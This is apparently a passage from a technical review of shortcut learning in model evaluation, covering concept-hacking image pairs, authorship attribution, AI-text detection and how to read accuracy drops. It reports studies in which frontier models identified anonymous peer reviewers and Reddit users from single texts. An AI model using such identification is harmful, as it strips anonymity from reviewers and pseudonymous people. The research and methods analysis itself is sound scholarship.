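Solving a grid puzzle also takes more than knowledge of physics, because the solver must see a few squares as falling objects and guess what the annotator had in mind. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, tended to look for an exact rule that would produce each output grid. That approach suited the existing puzzles but not the specially drawn ones, which usually have no such rule. PhysiCo gives good evidence that these models were far worse than people at connecting physics concepts with abstract pictures. Whether that counts as failing to understand gravity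 depends on whether understanding gravity includes recognizing it in such pictures.

### Concept hacking

Multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, can also be tested by changing the detail in a picture that decides the answer while keeping the question and most of the picture the same. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) call this concept hacking in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*.

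One example is a picture of a bridge that has the same width all along but seems to narrow in the distance. A model that understands perspective should answer that the width is constant. In an altered version of the picture, the bridge really does narrow. A model that has only learned that bridges in such pictures have a constant width will get this version wrong, because the familiar association is now misleading, as in an anti-test set.

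Li and colleagues made 45 such pairs and interpret the four possible results as follows:

| Ordinary picture | Altered picture | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model has the basic knowledge. |
| Right | Wrong | It used a shortcut. |
| Wrong | Right | It lacks the knowledge. |
| Wrong | Wrong | It lacks the knowledge. |

The third row covers models that take appearances literally. They answer that both bridges narrow, which happens to be right for the altered one. Using pairs keeps these models from getting credit for understanding.

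Most models scored above chance but below people on both the ordinary and the altered pictures, and almost none did equally well on both. One group, which included GPT-4o, did well on the ordinary pictures and worse than chance on the altered ones. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, because random mistakes would not push a model below chance. Another group showed the reverse pattern. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Multi-Modal Language Models Through Concept Hacking* that models of different sizes appeared in both groups, so larger models were not reliably free of either problem.

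The labels are less reliable for a single pair. A model that understands perspective but makes random mistakes on 20% of pictures would get both pictures right in 64% of pairs. It would be wrongly labeled as using a shortcut in 16% of pairs and as lacking the knowledge in 20%. The 45 pairs also cover nine abilities, with about five pairs each, which is too few to assess any one ability.

Li and colleagues also gave models a short description of the relevant concept before each of the 1,503 questions in their full benchmark. This raised average accuracy by more than 6%, the largest gain from any prompt they tried. Some of the models' mistakes therefore seem to come from failing to use knowledge that they can apply when reminded of it.

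## Naming the author of a text from style, topic or familiarity

In authorship attribution, a system usually chooses a text's author from a list of candidates, given samples of each candidate's writing. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, distinguish a closed version, in which the true author is always on the list, from an open version, in which the correct answer may be none of the candidates.

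A long-standing concern is that a system may recognize the subject rather than the writer. For example, it might pick the only gardener among the candidates because the text contains the word "compost". Style and subject are also hard to separate in principle. Miralles-González and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that many supposedly topic-independent style features varied with topic. A sailing log, for instance, probably contains more past-tense verbs than a tax guide, whoever writes it.

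### Holding the subject constant

Altakrori, Cheung and Fung addressed this worry in 2021 with the topic confusion task, an anti-test set in which the labels are authors and their subjects are swapped between training and testing. For example, Ann and Bill might write about sailing in the training texts while Carol and Dan write about tax law, and in the test Ann writes about tax law. If the system names Carol, it has probably relied on the subject. If it names Bill, it has failed to tell his style from Ann's.

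Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, varied the strength of the link between content and style. They used English translations of the Bible, which express the same content in different words, and trained RoBERTa to recognize which translation a passage came from. Some passages appeared in the data in every translation and others in only one. The researchers measured the overlap as

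α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

C is the passage and S is the translation. H(S) is the uncertainty about the translation before seeing the passage, and I(C; S) is how much of that uncertainty the passage removes. With two equally common translations, H(S) is 1 bit. If the translations share 40% of their passages, the other 60% can each be matched to one translation, while the shared passages give no information about which translation they came from. I(C; S) is therefore 0.6 bits and α is 0.4.

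The table gives accuracy with two translations, where guessing scores 50%.

| Overlap in training (α) | Test with the same overlap | Test with all passages shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 65.4% |
| 0.4 | 91.5% | 75.5% |
| 0.6 | 89.5% | 81.8% |
| 0.8 | 87.8% | 86.7% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 86.7% |

The classifier that scored best on its own kind of test scored worst on a second test, where content could no longer help. A classifier trained on fully shared passages scored 86.7% on this second test, so it could be solved without help from content. To check whether the classifiers' internal activations still identified the passage, Liu and colleagues used a probe to match passages to their counterparts in another translation. The probe succeeded more than 70% of the time when the training passages had no overlap, and less than 10% of the time when they overlapped fully. The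 experiment covers one old model and one unusual book, and a translation's wording is not quite the same as a person's style.

Miralles-González and colleagues reduce the role of content in another way. A language model rewrites the disputed text in a neutral style. The researchers then give a second model this neutral version, along with a candidate's text in both neutral and original form, and measure the probability it assigns to the actual wording of the disputed text. Since the neutral version already supplies the content, the candidate's sample should help mainly through its style. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method chose the right author for 89% of the English texts in one fan-fiction collection, but for only 21% in a noisy collection of company emails. The best of the other methods they tried scored 76% and 18%.

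### Naming a reviewer from one review

These systems all depend on a list of candidates or a fixed set of labels. In November, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*) gave language models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no candidates, writing samples, tools or web access. The models had to list their observations, weigh them, name a person and state their confidence.

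A model that had memorized a signed text could name its author without recognizing anything about the writing. To rule this out, the researchers used texts that were either private or appeared online after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The largest set consists of 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The conference never published the reviews or the reviewers' identities. One of the researchers, who had been the conference's program co-chair, ran this part of the study alone so that the others never saw the reviews.

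| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.4% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% |
| Private reviews by six researchers | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% |
| Published journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% |
| Papers on language processing | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% |
| Stories | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% |
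| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% |

Guessing would score close to zero on any of these sets. For papers, naming any co-author counted as correct, and for Reddit the model had to give the exact username. The ICML scores count answers with abbreviated first names or missing middle names as correct. Exact matching lowers Fable's score from 55.4% to 50.1%.

A few prolific writers account for some of Fable's score on Reddit, where its accuracy falls from 31% to 24% when every user counts equally. It still identified 26% of the 860 users at least once. When it stated a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time, so it was not naming people at random. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, had an average confidence of 43% on the public texts but was right on only 5% of them.

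### What the subject gives away

A specialist who reads an anonymous paper can often guess the author from the problem it tackles. To estimate how well a model could identify authors from such knowledge, Desai and colleagues chose 34 of the new papers, all of which the AI-text detector Pangram labeled as human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 only each paper's subject and asked it to name one early-career and one senior researcher who work on it. They specified in the prompt that they were not asking who had written the paper. When they provided the full text, they asked for the most likely junior and senior authors.

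| What Opus 5.5 saw | Question | Named a co-author |
|---|---|---|
| Five keywords | Who works on this? | 12% |
| Title and abstract | Who works on this? | 53% |
| Full text | Who wrote this? | 76% |

These percentages correspond to 4, 18 and 26 papers. A broad topic was rarely enough to name the author, but a precise description of the work was enough for more than half the papers.

The 23-point gap between the abstract and the full text does not measure the contribution of style, because the full text also contains more content, including the methods and the in-text citations, which the researchers left in. The abstract may already carry some of the authors' style, since they wrote it themselves. The change of question could also matter, since a model that suspected who had written a paper might have named someone else when asked only who works in the area. The gap amounts to just eight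 papers.

The subject was far less useful for identifying reviewers, probably because many people are qualified to review a given paper. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer of only 2.0% of 789 journal reviews when it saw the title and abstract of the paper under review, compared with 28.4% when it saw the review itself. With the title and abstract, it gave one name per paper, which limited its highest possible score to 87.3% because some papers had more than one reviewer.

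Desai and colleagues did not run a topic-only control on the ICML reviews because their ethics approval did not cover it, but the number of reviewers per paper gives a rough substitute. Conferences of this kind usually assign about three. A model that relied only on the paper's subject could not tell them apart, so it could be right on at most about a third of the reviews. Fable was right on 55%, well above that limit, so its answers must have depended on something in the individual reviews.

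The clues that identify a reviewer need not be stylistic. Reviewers sometimes cite their own work, which is an obvious clue. Among the published journal reviews, Fable named the reviewer in 80% of the 106 that cited the reviewer's own work and in 17% of the rest. Reviewers also describe their expertise and repeat their favorite objections. In one signed review in *Nature Sustainability*, Fable based its correct answer partly on style, citing British spelling and slightly non-native syntax, and partly on content, citing the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher and a specialist view about income and happiness.

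### Rewriting the text

As another control, Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice to make the author's style harder to identify while preserving the meaning. The table compares accuracy on the originals with average accuracy on the rewrites. Chance accuracy is close to zero, so retention is the second figure divided by the first.

| Texts | Opus 5.5 | Retention | Gemini 4 Argon | Retention |
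|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 34.7% → 31.4% | 90% | 31.7% → 25.0% | 79% |
| Stories | 20.1% → 16.4% | 81% | 18.6% → 15.9% | 85% |
| Published reviews | 20.8% → 14.8% | 71% | 23.5% → 15.3% | 65% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% → 10.4% | 62% | 10.0% → 6.9% | 69% |
| Private reviews | 41.2% → 15.6% | 38% | 40.7% → 15.0% | 37% |

The models seem to recognize papers mostly by content, which fits the result from titles and abstracts. On the private reviews, they lost most of their accuracy when the text was reworded. They kept most of it on rewritten stories, which is more surprising because literary style is supposed to be distinctive. Plots and themes may identify an author as well as wording does, or the rewriting may have left much of the style in place.

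Rewriting a text to remove its style can also remove a telling detail, such as a remark about the reviewer's own research. It also makes the text look AI-written, and the models rarely name a person for such texts. Fable named the reviewer of 45.4% of the journal reviews that Pangram labeled human and 3.5% of those it labeled AI. That contrast does not isolate the effect of wording either, because reviewers who let an AI write for them may also supply fewer of their own ideas or be less well known.

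### Familiar authors

The models were much more accurate on authors they rated as familiar. Desai and colleagues gave each model just a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of the stories and 78% of the published reviews by people it rated as well known. For people it rated as completely unknown, it was right on under 2% of texts. Fable's accuracy on the ICML reviews ranged from 0% for reviewers it rated 0 to 76% for those it rated 3. For Reddit accounts, Opus 5.5's rating was a better predictor of whether it could identify the account than the number of recent posts was, with an AUROC of 0.89 against 0.78.

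This dependence does not show whether the models use style or topic, because a model has to have seen a person's writing to learn either one. Familiarity would be a shortcut if the model used it in place of evidence, for example by narrowing the possible authors down to five specialists and naming the most famous. The model would then often be right about famous authors' texts but would wrongly credit them with their lesser-known colleagues' work. A direct test would use texts by little-known authors on a famous author's subject and count how often the model named the famous author.

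Popularity had a similar effect in an earlier experiment, but probably for another reason. Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the Inner Music*, gave Llama 3 8B passages of 20 to 50 words from 81 old novels by 27 authors. With no extra training, the model named the author of 33% of the passages. Its accuracy for each author correlated with the length of the author's Wikipedia page (r = 0.65), the researchers' measure of popularity. They suspect that the model had memorized the novels, which had long been public. Such contamination cannot explain the results on unpublished reviews.

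The correlation disappeared after fine-tuning on labeled passages. Accuracy for Marie Corelli, a less famous novelist, rose from 1% to 62%, while accuracy for Charles Dickens fell from 88% to 44%. Hicke and Mimno suggest that fine-tuning taught the model about unfamiliar authors but made it lose some of what it had memorized. They also hid names of people and places, an obvious content cue. On novels left out of the fine-tuning, this lowered accuracy by an average of only about 9% for Llama and 4% for another model, Flan-T5 XL. Shuffling the words lowered accuracy much more, so these models relied on word order, not only on which words were present.

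Models can also name authors with no text to recognize. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave three models just the titles and publication years of 9,108 academic papers and asked for the authors. They scored each answer by its error rate:

error rate = (H + U) / (M + H + U)

M is the number of correct names, H the number of wrong names, and U the number of true authors the model missed. If the authors are Ann and Ben and the model answers Ann and Carl, M, H and U are each 1 and the error rate is 2/3. For papers with at most two citations, the average error rate was above 98% for all three models. For the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt did not allow "I don't know" as an answer. For papers with a single author, the models gave an average of 2.5 names, of which 2.3 were wrong.

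GPT-4o did much better when it chose the right author team from four options. Even for the least cited papers, it got 79% of the way from chance to a perfect score. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models often have the information but fail to retrieve it. When a wrong option replaced one true author with a real collaborator of the first author, accuracy fell but stayed far above chance, so part of this success may come from knowing who works on the subject or with whom.

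Desai and colleagues saw a similar retrieval problem with Reddit accounts. Longer reasoning raised Fable's accuracy from 8% to 38% on accounts it rated as only a little familiar, but hardly changed its 88% accuracy on very familiar ones.

### Telling AI writing from human writing

Detecting AI text is also a form of authorship attribution, with two possible answers instead of thousands. Desai and colleagues had models judge separately whether a person or an AI wrote a text's prose and which of the two supplied its ideas. On 36,427 documents, Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon were right about the prose 94–95% of the time and about the ideas 89–90%.

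Opus 5.5 seems to use dates in a text as a shortcut for identifying its author. In 9.5% of its explanations of entirely human texts, it argued that the date ruled out a modern language model, as it would for an essay from 2015. It made the same argument about some texts in which an AI had rewritten a person's ideas. Its accuracy on the prose of those texts was 35.4%, compared with 80.3% when it did not mention the date.

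To check whether the models relied on dates, the researchers replaced every year in 190 documents with 2026. Each of the three models changed at most four of its 190 verdicts on prose and at most four on ideas, no more than when the researchers ran the same prompt twice, so the models were evidently not relying on the dates. Opus 5.5 may have cited the date to support a verdict it had reached on other grounds, which would explain why the argument so often accompanied a mistake. The weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did depend somewhat on the dates. It changed 30 of its verdicts on ideas, 29 of them from human to AI. The test covered only whether a human or an AI wrote the text, so it does not show whether dates help a model name a particular person.

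The researchers also asked which company's model had written an AI text. All 34 writing models worked from the same story prompts, news topics and briefs for opinion pieces, so the test controls for subject. Fable still named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its explanations, like those of Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, often cited punctuation. GPT texts had curly quotation marks, Gemini texts mixed curly and straight ones, and Claude texts had spaces around the dashes. These habits are fair evidence of origin, but a simple program could erase them.

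Style can also mislead. Fable, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. According to US security agencies, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from a Claude model. A separate comparison of word frequencies and punctuation also placed Kimi K3 closest to Claude. The wrong attributions therefore seem to come from a real resemblance in style.

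### Information that the answers do not use

A model can also contain the evidence it needs and still answer badly. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied this by testing six open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written German texts (chat messages, newspaper segments and summaries of textbook chapters).

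Probes that Laubrock trained on the models' internal activations separated human from AI texts well, as did simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases. In their own answers, the models did not separate the two, and they often ranked human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, helps to describe such failures by separating sensitivity, which is how well a judge's evidence distinguishes two kinds of item, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the judge requires before giving one of the answers. A model that nearly always answers "human" may be able to distinguish AI text from human text but have a strict criterion for answering "AI". In a pilot study with chat messages, Claude Opus 4.6 called at most 16% of the AI messages AI, yet its confidence ratings ranked AI messages above human ones with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.90,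 depending on the prompt. A strict criterion cannot explain an AUROC below chance, such as GPT-5.4-mini's 0.20 to 0.34, which means that the model tended to rate human messages as more likely to be AI than the actual AI messages.

The same Opus 4.6 correctly judged the prose of 84% of the documents in a sample used by Desai and colleagues. Those documents were mostly in English and averaged about 750 words, whereas the chat messages were in German and cut to 25 words. Most of the AI chat messages also imitated a particular student's style. A good score on one collection is therefore weak evidence of a good score on another.

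The effect of post-training on how the models used their information depended on the task. It made their answers less sensitive to the difference between the two kinds of text, lowering d′ (the distance between the average evidence for each kind, in standard deviations) by 0.34 on average. But when several base models did poorly at judging whether statements containing a negation were true, although probes could read the truth almost perfectly, post-training repaired their answers.

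One of Laubrock's experiments shows that a useful cue can reverse between collections. He added 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on the newspaper and textbook texts but became inverted on the chat messages. The answers followed the ranking of a probe he had trained on news. Whatever distinguished AI writing from human writing in the news apparently pointed the other way in the chats, making them an unplanned anti-test set.

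A probe can also use any feature that separates the labels in its training texts, including one found only in that collection. Its success therefore shows that the model's activations contain information useful for labelling that collection, not that the model represents AI authorship in general.

### When the topic is a shortcut

The topic of a text is evidence of who wrote it, and a careful investigator would use it. Suppose Ann and Bill write equally often, but half of Ann's articles are about compost and only 1% of Bill's are. The odds that an unsigned article about compost is Ann's rather than Bill's are then 50 to 1.

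Whether a system that relies on topic to name authors has learned a shortcut depends on where people will use it. Researchers tend to review papers in their own field, so a model that uses expertise to identify a reviewer will keep working on new reviews. The same method names the wrong person when a forger imitates a novelist's favorite themes or an employee writes anonymously about a colleague's specialty, because the topic no longer indicates the author.

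Naming the right author from the topic is never evidence that a model recognizes style, even when topic reliably predicts the author. A test of style needs texts on the same subject, like the Bible translations and the texts from the 34 AI models. Peer reviews would allow a similar test with human authors. A researcher could give a model three reviews of one paper and the names of the three reviewers, then ask it to match them. Knowing the paper's subject would not help, and guessing would match all three correctly one time in six. The researcher would also have to remove references to the reviewers' own work and choose reviewers with similar backgrounds, so that self-citation and expertise do not reveal who wrote each review.

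## What the size of an accuracy drop measures

Whether a 20-point drop in accuracy is a good or bad sign can depend on whether the alteration removed something the model should be using. Rewriting a text to hide its author's style should lower the accuracy of a model that recognizes authors by style. But moving the word "honestly" from five-star to one-star reviews should make no difference to a model that rates reviews by their content. The table compares the main alterations in the seven groups of experiments.

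| Experiments | What researchers changed | Same right answer? | What happens to the cue | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Which ratings go with a word, style or topic | Yes, unless rewriting shifts it | Reversed | Large drop |
| Language inference | New pairs in which word overlap misleads | New items | Reversed | Large drop |
| Language inference | Deleted all the nouns | Often unclear | Mostly kept | Small drop |
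| Multiple choice | Hid the question | Yes, by the answer key | Kept | Small drop |
| Multiple choice | Replaced the right option with "none of the other answers" | No | Removed | Large drop |
| Factual questions | Chose facts whose answer is not the name's most frequent companion | New items | Reversed | Large drop |
| Arithmetic | New names and numbers | Usually not | A memorized answer becomes wrong | Large drop |
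| Arithmetic | Added an irrelevant statement | Yes | Using every number becomes wrong | Large drop |
| Concepts | Asked for a use of the concept instead of a definition | New task | A memorized definition is not enough | Large drop |
| Authorship | Swapped the authors' subjects | Yes | Reversed | Large drop |
| Authorship | Reworded the text to hide the style | Yes | Topic kept, style removed | Small drop, if the test is meant to measure style |

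Even experiments with the same bad sign do not share a scale, since normally only a reversed cue pushes a model far below chance.

### A worked example with two labels

Suppose a model classifies reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and the two labels are equally common. The content, as far as the model can understand it, indicates the right label 70% of the time. A cue, such as formal style, indicates the right label 90% of the time in the training data. Errors from the content and the cue are independent. The model has learned both percentages and always picks the more probable label.

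Whether the model relies on the content or the cue affects its answer only when the two disagree. Suppose the content of a review gives odds of 7 to 3 that it is favourable, but the stylistic cue gives odds of 9 to 1 that it is unfavourable. The combined odds of a favourable review are 7 × 1 to 3 × 9, or 7 to 27, so the review has a 79% probability of being unfavourable, and the model follows the cue in every such case.

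Suppose a model follows a cue whenever one is present. It scores 90% on the normal test, where the cue is right 90% of the time. On a test altered so that the cue is right only 10% of the time, it scores 10%. On a neutral test with no cue, it has to use the content and scores 70%.

If the cue is instead right only 60% of the time, then when the cue and the content disagree, the odds are 7 × 4 to 3 × 6 in favour of the content. The model therefore follows the content and scores 70% on all three tests. If the cue stays at 90% but the model's reading of the content is right 95% of the time, the odds favour the content by 19 to 9, and the model scores 95% on all three.

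| Content right | Cue right in training | Normal test | Neutral test | Anti-test set | Drop from normal to anti-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 90% | 70% | 10% | 80 points |
| 70% | 60% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 95% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| 50% (no information) | 90% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 80 points |

The models in the first two rows understand content equally well, but one loses 80 points and the other loses none. The drop measures how strong the cue is relative to the content as the model reads it, and the model's ability affects only the content side. The model in the last row understands nothing, but its drop is the same as the first model's, and only the neutral test distinguishes the two.

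Real drops are rarely all or nothing, because some texts are clearer than others. Suppose the content is right 95% of the time on half the reviews and 70% on the other half, with a 90% cue. The model follows the content on the clear reviews and the cue on the vague ones. It scores 92.5% on the normal test and 52.5% on the anti-test set. In general,

drop = s × (2q − 1)

where s is the share of items on which the cue outweighs the content, and q is how often the cue is right in the normal test. Here the drop is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 points. If the researchers had built both tests with a weaker cue (q = 75%), the same model would have lost only 25 points. The size of a drop therefore also depends on how strong a cue the researchers put in the tests, which is one reason to be careful when comparing drops from different papers.

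The model in this example makes the best possible use of its training data, so its drop does not reveal a flaw in how it learned. Hermann and colleagues use the term "shortcut bias" only for a departure from such an ideal classifier. If the content is right 85% of the time and the cue 80%, for example, an ideal classifier follows the content. A model that follows the cue instead, because the cue is easier to extract, scores 80% on the normal test and 20% on the anti-test set. This model has a shortcut bias, even though its drop is smaller than that of the ideal model in the first row (60 points against 80).

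### Other causes of a drop

Accuracy can also fall when no cue is involved, for example because the altered items are harder. Suppose a model solves 95% of two-step problems and 80% of four-step problems, and a test contains equal numbers of each. If rewriting turns half the two-step problems into four-step problems, the score falls from 87.5% to about 84%.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new tests for two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10. They concluded that the drops came from slightly harder images rather than from years of competition on the old tests.

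Editing can also change an item's right answer while the answer key stays the same, and these wrong labels lower the scores of better models more. Suppose this happens to 10% of the items in a two-label test. A model that judges 95% of the items correctly scores 86% (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5%), a drop of 9 points. A model that judges 70% correctly scores 66%, a drop of 4 points.

How often an edit makes the answer key wrong depends on the type of edit. *perturber* (2026) describes a tool that alters test questions. Its developers had a language model judge whether 313 altered texts kept their meaning. The model judged that all the formatting changes kept it, but only 74% of the word-level changes did. A change of meaning does not always change the answer, so the share of word-level changes that make the key wrong is probably lower than 26%. Unedited tests can have faulty keys too. Ansari and colleagues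 report that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after experts corrected or removed faulty physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam.

Accuracy can also drop because a model shifts towards one answer. Suppose a test has 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable reviews, and a model gets 40 of each right. Odd wording then makes it more inclined to answer "favourable" but leaves it just as able to tell the two kinds apart. If it now gets 49 of the favourable reviews right, signal detection theory (under its usual assumption of normally distributed evidence) predicts that it will get only about 18 of the unfavourable ones right, so its accuracy will fall from 80% to 67%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to 96–99% of the items in three inference tests when the nouns were removed. Centred accuracy corrects for such shifts, and it raised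 Qwen3.8-27B's score on one of the tests by 10 points.

Floor and ceiling effects limit how far a score can move. On a two-option test, a model that scores 55% can lose only 5 points before it reaches chance, while a model that scores 95% can lose 45. Retention, the share of above-chance performance that survives, corrects for the floor but not for the ceiling. A very capable model may have more evidence than it needs on most items, so it can lose some without making mistakes. If the average evidence for the two labels is 4 standard deviations apart, accuracy is 97.7%, and narrowing that gap by 1 standard deviation lowers accuracy by 4 points. If the gap starts at 2 standard deviations, the same narrowing lowers accuracy by 15 points, from 84% to 69%.

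A difference in starting accuracy can also strengthen a finding. OLMo 3 32B scored 93.6% on the intact inference items that a hypothesis-only classifier got right and 87.4% on the others. Removing the nouns lowered its accuracy less on the first group, where it had further to fall, so a floor effect cannot explain the smaller drop.

Comparing models with equal starting scores avoids some of these problems. *AgentPerturb* (2026) reports that frontier models with identical scores on ordinary agent tasks had their scores fall by very different amounts when the tasks changed. But each benchmark had only 25 ordinary tasks, which gives a score of 80% a standard error of 8 points, so models with the same score may differ in ability.

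Sampling error also affects larger tests. If a model solves 80% of problems, its score on a 100-problem test has a standard error of 4 points. The difference between its scores on two separate tests of that size has a standard error of √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points, so chance alone could plausibly produce a drop of 11 points. Sampling error was the main objection in the reanalysis of GSM-Symbolic.

### Neutral tests and harmless edits

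Researchers can build a neutral test by deleting the cue, which measures how well the model can answer from the content alone, or by assigning the cue at random, which measures whether the model uses the content when a cue is present. The model in the first row of the table above scores 70% on the first test but 50% on the second, because it still follows the cue.

Deleting a cue word can also fail to produce a neutral test, because the word's absence can be a cue too. When Zhou and colleagues added "honestly" to Reddit comments, BERT's accuracy was only 2.6 points lower on unmodified comments (88.8%) than on comments with the helpful word (91.4%). But its macro F1 fell from 0.834 to 0.707, so it did noticeably worse on some emotions without the word. If most of the test comments were emotionally neutral, the word's absence would have pointed to the right answer and kept accuracy high.

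Another control is to make changes that should not matter and see how much accuracy falls anyway. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, did this for eight benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They used four kinds of edit:

- word-level changes, such as typos and extra spaces
- padding, such as quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt
- added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase
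- paraphrases

Romanou and colleagues had a language model judge samples of every type of edit, and three experts also checked the riskiest ones. The edits kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases. This is much higher than *perturber*'s 74% for word-level changes, but the criteria differ. Romanou and colleagues checked whether the question still had the same answer and all the information needed to find it, which is more relevant to an accuracy drop.

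The table gives the average drop across six multiple-choice benchmarks, in percentage points, for four of the eight models, none of which is current.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

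If typos lower a model's accuracy by 7 points, a 7-point drop on an altered test is not evidence of a shortcut, and a 30-point drop leaves roughly 23 points to explain. These figures set a high baseline, however, because each one comes from the most damaging edit of its kind. When an experiment makes only one alteration, the resulting drop needs to be compared with the average drop from harmless edits, not the largest.

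The baseline should also change the questions as much as the altered test does. More typos lowered accuracy further, and some pairs of edits lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%, far more than single edits did. If a test adds five phrases to a question, as one of the inference tests does, the baseline should add five harmless ones.

The size of a drop also depends on how the model has to answer. Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, added one word to the end of 900 questions and required models to answer with a single token. An unrelated word such as "banana" lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 59.1% to 45.9%, while with a polite word such as "please" it was 59.9%. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant. Additions can also be harmless on average. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) describes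 a check in which 26 models answered high-school statistics questions 30 times with extra context and 30 times without it, and the differences centred on zero.

Harmless edits, such as minor typos, show how sensitive a model is to wording, but they do not correct for differences in difficulty. In *LANTERN* (2026), replacing the right option with "None of these" lowered accuracy more than adding minor typos did. Sensitivity to small changes in the text is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, but the questions with "None of these" may also be harder.

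### How much of the variation comes from wording

Romanou and colleagues also divide the variation in a model's answers into two parts:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. V_item arises because some questions are harder than others, and V_prompt arises because a model can answer one version of a question correctly and another version incorrectly. V_prompt's share of the total is called "brittleness".

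Suppose a model answers many versions of each of 100 questions. It gets 60 questions right every time, 20 wrong every time, and the other 20 right half the time. Its accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The 20 unstable questions contribute 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so brittleness, their share of the total, is 0.05/0.21, or about 24%.

Brittleness was about half for most of the open models and more than 25% for the commercial ones, but these shares do not translate directly into accuracy drops. A model that always gets 96 of 100 questions right and gets the other four right half the time has a brittleness of 51%, although it is 98% accurate. Romanou and colleagues give a similar explanation for the high brittleness of MMLU, where many models already do well and sensitivity to wording has become the main remaining difference.

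They ran each version only once, so V_prompt also includes any randomness in the model's answers. Repeating the unchanged test would separate that randomness from the effect of the differences between versions, as Desai and colleagues did when they altered the dates in documents.

### New items, people and paired comparisons

Newly written items are a good control only if they are about as difficult as the items they are compared with. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could check this for their new inference items by comparing accuracy before they removed any words. The models scored 98–100% on the items with familiar cues and 93–98% on those without, so the two sets were close in difficulty but not equal. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer.

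*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) proposes replacing the wrong options in multiple-choice questions with city names to help find faulty questions. The right option should then be obvious, so a question that a model still gets wrong may have a faulty answer key and should be checked.

Testing people on both versions shows whether the altered items are harder in general or only for models. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* compared people and models on the original ImageNet images and the new photographs of Recht and colleagues. One person's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.8% and another's from 97.3% to 96.5%, while every model lost 5% to 8%. The new images were therefore harder mainly for models. The paper also scored answers more generously, accepting several correct labels for an image. With the original labels, even the best models had lost 11%, so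 part of that drop probably came from the labels.

When each altered item has an original, researchers can compare the two item by item. Here are two models that each lose 5 points on 200 pairs:

| Model | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 | about 1% |
| B | 25 | 15 | about 15% |

This calculation, known as McNemar's test, uses only the pairs in which the result changed and tests whether those changes go mainly in one direction. Model A's drop is probably real. Model B's answers changed often but in both directions, which looks more like unreliability. The two overall scores alone would not show this difference.

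### Whether model rankings survive

People often use benchmarks only to choose the better of two models. If an altered test lowers every score by the same amount, their choice stays the same. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt argues that the main scientific value of benchmarks is in ranking models. Accuracy figures differ even between similar datasets, but the order of models is surprisingly stable. As an extreme case, he cites ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible except in size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

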